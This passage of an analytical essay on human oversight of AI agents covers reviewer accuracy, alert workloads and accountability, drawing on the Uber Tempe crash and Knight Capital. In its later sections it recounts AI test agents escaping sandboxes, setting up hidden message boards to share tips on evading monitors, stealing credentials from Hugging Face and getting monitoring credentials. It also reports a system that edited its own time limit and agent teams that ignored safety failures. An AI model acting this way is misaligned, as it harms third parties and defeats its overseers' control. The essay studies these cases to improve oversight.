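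The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When people saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they did better on sentences the model had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong, so there was no reliable gain overall. Only one format, which showed search results and quoted evidence but no reasoning or verdict, helped people where the model was right without doing harm where it was wrong. It raised accuracy on the first group from 71.3% to 79.3% and made no reliable difference on the second. With this help, the combined accuracy of people and model reached 91.3%.

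Such a division of labour depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried it with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on a much wider range of questions. Adding people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions.

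Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two likeliest answers, each with an explanation, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions, but they did not become significantly better at overruling wrong ones. This matters for products such as Amazon's Kiro, whose reviewer asks the user when it is uncertain. Before relying on that feature, a team should check that the monitor makes more errors in the cases it marks as uncertain.

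*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to approving an agent's actions. In the main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

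Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four screens:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
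| The same facts, with the relevant events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen shows what the action would do ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows") but leaves the reviewer to decide whether that breaks the restriction. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further benefit of organising that information is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate was 7.9 points fewer harmful approvals, with a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Both of the fuller screens also made the work more demanding. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of these screens.

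These results probably overstate how well reviewers would do in practice. Half the requests they saw were harmful, which gave them much more reason to be suspicious than a programmer normally has, and even with the best screen, almost a quarter of the harmful requests got through. That screen also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and in real use a reviewer would see no warning about the ones it missed.

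Still, it seems fairly clear that a company's own approval screen should show reviewers the facts before the monitor's opinion. In the branch-deletion example, the screen should list the branches that would be deleted, say who last edited each one and when, and note that they are on the shared server. Until the reviewer has decided, it can leave out the monitor's opinion that the user asked for a clean-up.

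### How many alerts a person has to read

Better screens take longer to read, and a busy monitor produces a lot of them. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- real alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- total: about 5,090

About one alert in 57 is real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 98% of the time. Reading them all would take 47 hours at 33 seconds each, the median for the last of the screens above.

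The ten harmful actions that the monitor missed are not among these alerts, so even the most attentive reviewer could not find them. The reviewer can usefully release the 5,000 harmless actions, but may also release some of the 90 harmful ones by mistake. A company is therefore wrong to describe its alert reviewer as a second line of defence against the monitor's misses.

To find the misses, someone has to read actions that the monitor did not flag. A random sample of 5,000 from the roughly 995,000 unflagged actions has a 5% chance of including any of the ten misses. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Union's data protection supervisor, points out that sampling finds harm only after it has happened, and recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. For example, if half the misses were among 2,000 deletions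 on shared servers, a person could read all 2,000 and might find those five.

The company could also make the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts false alarms to 0.1% but catches only 80 of the harmful actions, leaving the reviewer with about 1,080 alerts. If the shorter list helps the reviewer pay attention and confirm 70% of the real alerts instead of 50%, the company stops 56 harmful actions instead of 45. These percentages are invented, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled reviewers who tire and also found that, beyond some point, referring more actions to people makes a system less safe. The paper did not test people, so a company would need to find that point for its own reviewers.

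### Testing the reviewers

Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, assigning a reviewer is not evidence of effective oversight, so a company should measure its reviewers' performance as it measures its monitor's.

Airports already test security staff this way, using a technique called Threat Image Projection. It inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images that staff examine, and they learn at once whether they caught or missed each one. The EDPS recommends it both as a test and as a way of keeping people alert. A company could similarly plant harmful commands, disarmed so that they can't run, among its alerts to reveal errors of commission and among the unflagged actions that people sample to reveal errors of omission. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted commands, their true catch rate is probably between 67%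 and 89%, so a test of this size is precise enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing.

Planted tests cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include, and reviewers may learn to recognise their style. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these tests are a form of workplace surveillance. A manager could use the results to rank staff, who would then concentrate on spotting the tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could instead lead to a break, a change of task or retraining, which seems wise if the company wants honest results.

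A company can also watch for signs that reviewers are becoming less careful, which takes less work than planting tests. Review times may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer may stop asking for more information even when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, because skilled reviewers are also fast, but they can help a company decide when to plant more tests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A product that turns them into standing permission could keep allowing actions that a person approved only because they were tired.

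Limiting workload is an obvious response to the decline Anthropic measured, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation and shifts. But the testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so rest alone would not have made them good reviewers. In Yan's study, people who saw 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than those who saw 18. Limiting the number of alerts is necessary when people face thousands, but reviewers should also see better evidence on the screen.

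Reviewers also need to be allowed to work slowly. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to issue debt notices between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without proper review. An assessor can ask what happens to a reviewer who falls behind, and whether anyone has been criticized for stopping something that turned out to be harmless.

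A second reviewer may help if the two judge independently. The EDPS contrasts this with having one person confirm another's decision, where the first judgement can bias the second. For the same reason, reviewers could record their own view before they see the monitor's output. Both methods take time, so they suit a small number of high-stakes actions better than a list of 5,000 alerts.

Training has a more limited role. The EDPS cites research suggesting that experiencing a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent the bias, and with the Pakistani doctors' results. A company should train reviewers on the monitor's real mistakes and still test them afterward.

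### Whether reviewing wears away the skill it needs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that loss of skill is a worse long-term problem than fatigue. They say that people who mostly approve an agent's work, like the drivers of automated cars mentioned earlier, lose the ability to see what is wrong with it. They build on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves its operators least prepared to take over when it fails. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.

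Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines does not show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow as they happen. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from developers' own accounts, so it remains unclear how fast the decline happens among people who supervise agents.

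In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. However, these people were researching the facts themselves, which is much closer to practising a skill than approving commands is. As they improved, showing them the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help at all. The display that works best for a new reviewer may therefore not suit the same reviewer a year later, so a company should repeat its tests as its reviewers gain experience.

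The usual remedy for lost skill is regular work without AI. The team leader might clear out old branches by hand every few months, which is slower but keeps them able to recognize unfinished work. It is hard to make time for this when a deadline is close.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor reviewing could change the agent. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not something they have observed, and say developers should check approvals against an independent measure of review quality before training on them.

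Some checks depend much less on vigilance, because the person has information that the monitor lacks. A colleague who edited a branch yesterday can say at once whether anyone still needs it, without reading 50 prompts first. The testers in Anthropic's study had no such knowledge. When a company can consult a person about only a few actions, it should choose the ones where somebody has this kind of knowledge and ask that person.

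## Naming the people who answer for the system

Somebody has to decide which actions go to the colleague who edited the branch and which the monitor may settle alone. If a company never says who decides, it will end up using the settings the product came with, which nobody at the company chose. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight "does not arise incidentally", even where the law requires it, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. A company has to assign people to oversight and train them.

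### Five decisions that need an owner

At least five decisions about a monitor need an owner. In the case of the deleted branches, the developer, the employer and the programmer could each have assumed that one of the others had made all five.

- What the monitor may approve. The developer writes default rules and expects customers to adapt them. The employer treats the defaults as expert advice, and the programmer assumes that whoever bought the product has read them.
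- How suspicious an action must look before the monitor flags it. The developer may set one threshold for everyone, as Anthropic did when it accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms. The employer may not know about that trade, and the programmer notices only that the monitor rarely interrupts.
- Which systems it covers. The developer knows which of its own products include the monitor, but not what else the company runs. The employer believes that "our agents" are all covered, and so does a programmer who starts using an agent from a different supplier.
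- When someone may switch it off. The developer provides the switch and leaves its use to the customer. The employer expects people to ask first, but a programmer with a deadline and a wrongly blocked command may take an unlocked setting as permission.
- Whether its known miss rate is acceptable. The developer publishes a figure and assumes that customers who keep using the monitor have accepted it. The employer assumes that a reputable supplier wouldn't sell a monitor that wasn't good enough, and the programmer has never seen the figure.

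The miss rate is the easiest of these to overlook because no setting corresponds to it. A company accepts it just by leaving the monitor running, but someone should accept it deliberately and be named as responsible for it.

### The moral crumple zone

When nobody is responsible for these decisions, the blame for an accident tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human protects the technology, which continues to look faultless.

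Unlike ordinary scapegoating, blaming a human operator for an automated system's failure doesn't require anyone to plan it. Elish gives the example of aircraft autopilots. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

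Elish also discusses a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, so it was up to Vasquez to respond. She had looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before.

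The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed the phone was streaming a television show. Her lawyers countered that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez is not a pure example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a clear view of the road and could have braked.

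But other people had decided that so much should depend on her. The NTSB found that:

- Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.
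- About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.
- Managers rarely checked the video from the cameras that filmed operators. In the ten months or so before the crash, their checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed that route in self-driving mode 73 times.
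- Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations had those duties as well.

The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the operator's and driving system's mistakes "symptoms of a deeper problem", as quoted in Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*.

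Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family when prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment. "The defendant had one job and one job only," a prosecutor told the court, as NHPR reports. A judge sentenced Vasquez to three years of supervised probation.

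Uber's arrangement was flawed because it gave Vasquez alone the long, monotonous job of watching a machine, which people do badly, after the company had removed two things that might have made up for her lapses. People at Uber decided that the car could run without its emergency braking and accepted the risk that a lone operator would look away. Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, they never had to explain those decisions at a trial.

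A person who has to judge 5,000 alerts a month from an AI monitor is in a similar position. If they approve a harmful action, the record will show their name, but it may not show who set the threshold that produced so many alerts.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In US share trading, automated checks have monitored automated systems for well over a decade, and the law specifies who must control them. The industry's best-known failure, at Knight Capital, shows why that responsibility matters. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order whose findings the firm neither admitted nor denied.

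Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, and a technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

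When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began processing customers' orders with Power Peg and kept trading after the orders were complete. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent 97 emails to a group of employees, identifying an error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, employees generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them. Apparently, nobody in the group had the specific job of dealing with them.

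Knight also had a monitoring tool, which senior staff used after the market opened to watch an enormous position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the flow of orders. The tool raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already, and it became inaccurate when trading was heavy. Knight had also given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

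### What the market access rule requires

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced for firms that trade directly on exchanges. The rule requires automated checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it appears to be a mistake or would take the firm or its customer past a preset financial limit. The firm must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, with limited exceptions.

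The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) gives its staff's view of what this means. A firm may buy the software, but only the firm may adjust the required checks, and it can't just take the supplier's word that they work, even if the supplier is an exchange. It should be ready to show why it chose a particular limit and how it makes sure the limit is still appropriate. If it raises a limit after orders have reached it, it must record the reasons.

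A firm can hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker and better placed to carry them out. The firm needs a written contract specifying each side's duties, and it remains ultimately responsible. It can't hand over the financial checks.

The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC estimates that about 500 firms each spend around 160 hours a year complying, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely*. This seems a modest burden next to a $460 million loss.

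In March 2012, less than five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this was an unintentional drafting error but still a violation. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error.

More seriously, the reviews behind the certificate never considered what would happen if the system that sent out orders malfunctioned. Employees also disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. The rule had identified a person at the top of the firm to answer for the system, but that person did not know about the danger. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

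### What carries over to AI monitors

Most of these duties would suit AI monitors. A company could test a monitor on its own agents' actions instead of relying on the vendor's figures, and record why it chose a threshold and who later changed it. A contract between developer and deployer could assign each of the five decisions to one of them, so that neither could assume the other had made it. A senior person could sign a statement covering the whole arrangement.

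The rule also distinguishes preventing an action from undoing it. SEC staff do not accept a system that sends a forbidden order and immediately tries to cancel it, because the order might go through first. A monitor that only reads transcripts afterwards would not meet this standard either.

The main difference is that trading limits are fixed rules, while an approval reviewer has to interpret what a user wanted. If a limit is $2 million, anyone can submit a test order for $3 million to see whether the software blocks it, and the result should be the same tomorrow. A chief executive can reasonably certify such a control. A small change in wording may change the reviewer's decision, so nobody can honestly certify that it will prevent the deletion of colleagues' work.

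Fixed rules can fail too. Knight capped the prices of its orders, but the cap did not apply to orders received before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the trouble. Someone could have found that gap by reading the rule carefully, but reading an AI monitor's instructions won't reveal every case it will misjudge.

A certificate for an AI monitor should cover the agent's permissions and the monitor separately. If someone has tried to delete a shared branch from the agent's account and been refused, the signer can state without qualification that the account has no permission to do so. For the monitor, the signer can vouch only for a measured miss rate.

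Exclusive control is also harder to achieve because the developer can change the monitor's model and default rules. Yearly certification would be too slow to keep up with these changes, since Anthropic replaced its reviewer's model within eight months of introducing auto mode.

Companies that run AI agents also have weaker incentives to be careful than Knight did. Knight's failure moved share prices and cost some other investors money, but Knight bore most of the damage, so it had a strong reason to prevent it. A company whose agent leaks a stranger's data may lose very little. It would be risky to assume that such companies will adopt these duties voluntarily.

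### When teams of AI agents leave safety to each other

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others who could help are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in teams of AI agents.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how to balance safety against cost. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

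The teams' programs usually caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 1 to 5 points for the remaining two.

Another model read the transcripts to find out why. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, make excuses for it or leave it to another agent. Across all the models, single agents had an advantage of 24 points. This fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

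Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. It worked better for the manager to appoint a safety lead, a coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. This raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, and by 32 points when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements.

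Caution raises the safety score, because a program that treated every patient would catch every case. These gains therefore partly reflect a willingness to spend more. The evidence was also weaker in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where the agents' behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five were Claude models, and none of the agents was an approval reviewer.

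Still, a company that runs an agent, an approval reviewer and a transcript reader has a similar structure. Each model has instructions for its own part of the work, but perhaps none has instructions to check the combined result. It would take little effort to try giving one model that task and the permissions it needs.

Making an AI model the safety lead for a team of agents would not make that model accountable, because, like any AI monitor, it has no obligation to answer for its decisions and nothing to lose. If a hospital used such a team and the agents missed a case of sepsis, the family could demand an explanation only from people, such as whoever set up the team and decided that the lead's checks were sufficient.

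An AI serving as safety lead may help a system meet the tracking condition, but the tracing condition still requires a person. People may also see the title "safety lead" and assume that a person has the job. An assessor should be suspicious if a model holds the safety role on a company's organisation chart and nobody can say who reads its reports.

### The case against naming one person

Critics could say that naming one responsible person creates a moral crumple zone in advance, meaning someone who will take the blame for failures they had little control over. After a failure, managers can fire that person without examining the budget or the supplier's design. Colleagues may also stop paying attention to safety because they see it as that person's job.

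Elish's account of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 supports this worry. Early news reports blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes. The operators knew something was wrong, but they lacked the information or authority to fix it.

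However, leaving the decisions without an owner doesn't protect anyone. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat. Naming an owner beforehand at least gives the company a chance to choose someone who can prevent the harm.

The better reply to the objection is that authority, information and time must come with the name. This follows from the rule of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that responsibility should not exceed authority, or authority exceed ability. Suppose the team leader is the person who accepts the reviewer's miss rate on the shared server. The leader then needs:

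- authority to remove the agent's permissions or stop it altogether, even if this delays a project (at a developer, the equivalent might be the authority to halt an evaluation);
- information, including test results on the team's own commands and direct notice of any change the vendor makes;
- time set aside for this work, and a deputy who can do it when the leader is away.

If one of these is missing, responsibility should move to whoever withheld it. For example, the leader might ask for two days to test a new version of the reviewer, and the head of department might refuse because of a deadline. The head has then accepted the new version's unknown miss rate, and that decision should go on the record. This rule makes scapegoating harder and gives senior people a reason to provide the two days.

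The five decisions can have different owners, as long as each has one. Preferably, the person who accepts the risk should not have targets that depend on speed. The NTSB reports that after the Tempe crash, Uber set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager and made its safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. Any employee could now ask to stop testing over a safety concern.

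Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The system sends a report to the driver's supervisor, who has to examine the video and decide what to do, whereas no one at Knight was responsible for reviewing the 97 emails and acting on them.

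## Escalating alerts and deciding when to stop

An alert protects people only if it reaches someone able and willing to stop the agent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous two months, and each time the work carried on or soon restarted.

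The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes without direct internet access and left off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone. But the sandboxes all got software from an internal service called Artifactory, and agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other there.

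### What people decided, and when

OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on 26 August. According to these documents, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access in late May, while OpenAI was training new models.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

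The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their activity caused an Artifactory outage. Responders who investigated the next day found that someone or something had gained administrator access to the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or see why the agents' communication mattered. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

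A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and they set up a new message board that day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and took credentials, source code and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged odd activity involving Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face had already changed two of them because of the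 attack. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack nine days after the intrusion began, partly because of information from Hugging Face.

The public learned about the earliest warnings late. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the events that OpenAI described in a conference talk three weeks before its report. The timeline includes neither the late-May sighting nor the advice of 27 June.

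### The monitoring that was not running

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Deciding which systems a monitor covers is one of the five decisions that need an owner, and OpenAI has not said who, if anyone, made it here.

Some safeguards had to be off, since a filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking. But a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff doesn't affect the score, so the reason for leaving it off must have been something else, such as cost, haste or a mistake.

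A later disclosure suggests that haste was a factor. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation published on 29 September. Two employees had emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra protections followed. The warning concerned testing in general, so the executives may not have had ExploitGym in mind when they dismissed it, but they had been told that monitoring was inadequate.

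OpenAI later tested what its monitors would have done and found that the system it was running by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. However, for its review of the incident, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise these kinds of behaviour. If the system it tested includes those improvements, the result is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar incident. OpenAI has also not published how many false pages the same system would have sent.

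The basic finding is still believable, because the agents hid very little in their reasoning. One wrote that they were "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", which only a poor monitor would miss.

### Whether a page would have been enough

The first secrets left Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI estimates that the page would have gone out more than 24 hours earlier. If responders had then worked as fast as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping the runs more than 18 hours before the secrets left, but if they had made the same judgement as on 27 June, they would not have stopped the runs at all.

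The second possibility is a serious one because the responders of 27 June knew which evaluation was responsible and knew about the message board and the route into the network. On 5 July staff did act quickly, but the company restarted the evaluations two days later. In both cases the failure was in the decision that followed a working alert.

An alert from a chain-of-thought monitor would have been less ambiguous than those were. In a hacking test, a port sweep may be part of the task, but an agent's stated plan to attack another company is much harder to explain as part of the test.

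But people get used to alarming things. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that "we always try to patch them". Someone with that experience could see another page as a routine request to patch a hole. A page would probably have helped, but I would be confident of that only if the person who received it also had to stop the run or justify continuing.

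### The two conditions applied to each decision

The most important human reason here is that a company's test agents should not attack anyone outside the test. For each decision, an assessor can ask whether the arrangement responded to that reason (tracking) and whether somebody understood the situation and expected to be held accountable for it (tracing).

| Decision | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
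| Run the evaluations without chain-of-thought monitoring | Failed: nothing in place would notice what the agents intended | Unclear, though the Times report points to executives |
| Late May: carry on after the sighting | Failed: the sighting changed nothing that mattered | The team knew what it saw, but perhaps not that it had to act |
| 27 June: let the run continue | Failed: the alert was correct and the run went on | The on-call staff knew the most, but they only advised |
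| 5 to 7 July: repair Artifactory and restart | Partly met: staff fixed the flaw they had found, but not the agents' attempts to get out | Failed on a strict reading, because different people held the knowledge and the authority |
| 19 July: stop the runs | Met, five and a half hours late | Largely met: responders investigated and acted |

In its account of 27 June, OpenAI uses the word "advised" but does not say who received the advice and was then supposed to decide. If the on-call staff thought that the evaluation's owners would decide, and the owners took the advice as a decision, then the run continued without anyone deciding that it should.

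The restart on 7 July closely resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's story of the programmers and the commanders. Some employees knew about the message board, and others had the authority to keep the evaluations closed. The leaders still meet the looser reading of the tracing condition because they could have found out, since their own responders had found the message board on Artifactory ten days earlier. That may be enough to blame them afterwards, but it did not help Hugging Face.

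Another disclosure makes the restart harder to defend. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also spent about two months using a nearly abandoned German programming wiki as a message board, where they traded tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that employees had found out. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had first learned of the activity. If anyone at the company knew about the wiki before 7 July, they should have recognized the board on Artifactory as repeated behavior.

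The on-call staff may have had a good reason for their advice. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the technical report, criticises the report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, an outsider can't tell a careful judgement that turned out badly from indifference.

### A pause unless someone can rule out danger

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It has also changed what happens after an alert:

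1. The monitors notify security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes of finding something worrying.
2. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the experiment, and they are expected to pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
3. If nobody responds within a short time, software will end the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this in August, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.
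4. Written rules will define which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The second step matters most because it makes stopping the default when responders are unsure, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop. The third step applies the same default when nobody responds, much as Claude Code refuses its most destructive commands when no user answers.

An hour can pass between the monitor's finding and the pause, which is a long time for these agents. At 04:35 on 11 July, they uploaded the file that gave them a way into Hugging Face, and its credentials were on their message board by 05:04. A pause an hour after the upload would have been too late to protect those credentials, but it would still have prevented most of the damage, because the agents did not run their first command on Hugging Face's machines until 16:07.

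On 19 July, the same deadlines would have paused the runs by 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. But staff didn't connect that alert with ExploitGym until later, so at 13:03 they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by type of agent or task. It will also need a complete list of what is running, because by 23 July staff had reported that every workload of the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

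The rule also depends on what counts as a false alert. The alert of 27 June was true, since the port sweep happened and agents caused it, but the responders judged that it didn't matter. Under the new procedure, somebody could still dismiss an alert like this by calling the activity normal for a hacking test and closing the alert as false. A company that copies this rule should define an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or was within the written limits of the test.

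OpenAI should also apply the rule to every source of alerts. It describes the 30-minute pause as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, but the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a network security tool. The company says its planned escalation triggers will also cover security signals. That coverage could become important soon. Nolan reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the reasoning of its next model, Astra, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. If agents stop describing their plans in their reasoning, monitors that rely on those descriptions will page staff less often.

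Finally, the agents must not be able to reach the stop mechanism. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an automated research system from Sakana AI that tried to edit the code to extend the time limit for each experiment when its experiments ran over. OpenAI's agents got much further when they obtained credentials for the monitoring tool.

### What a needless pause costs

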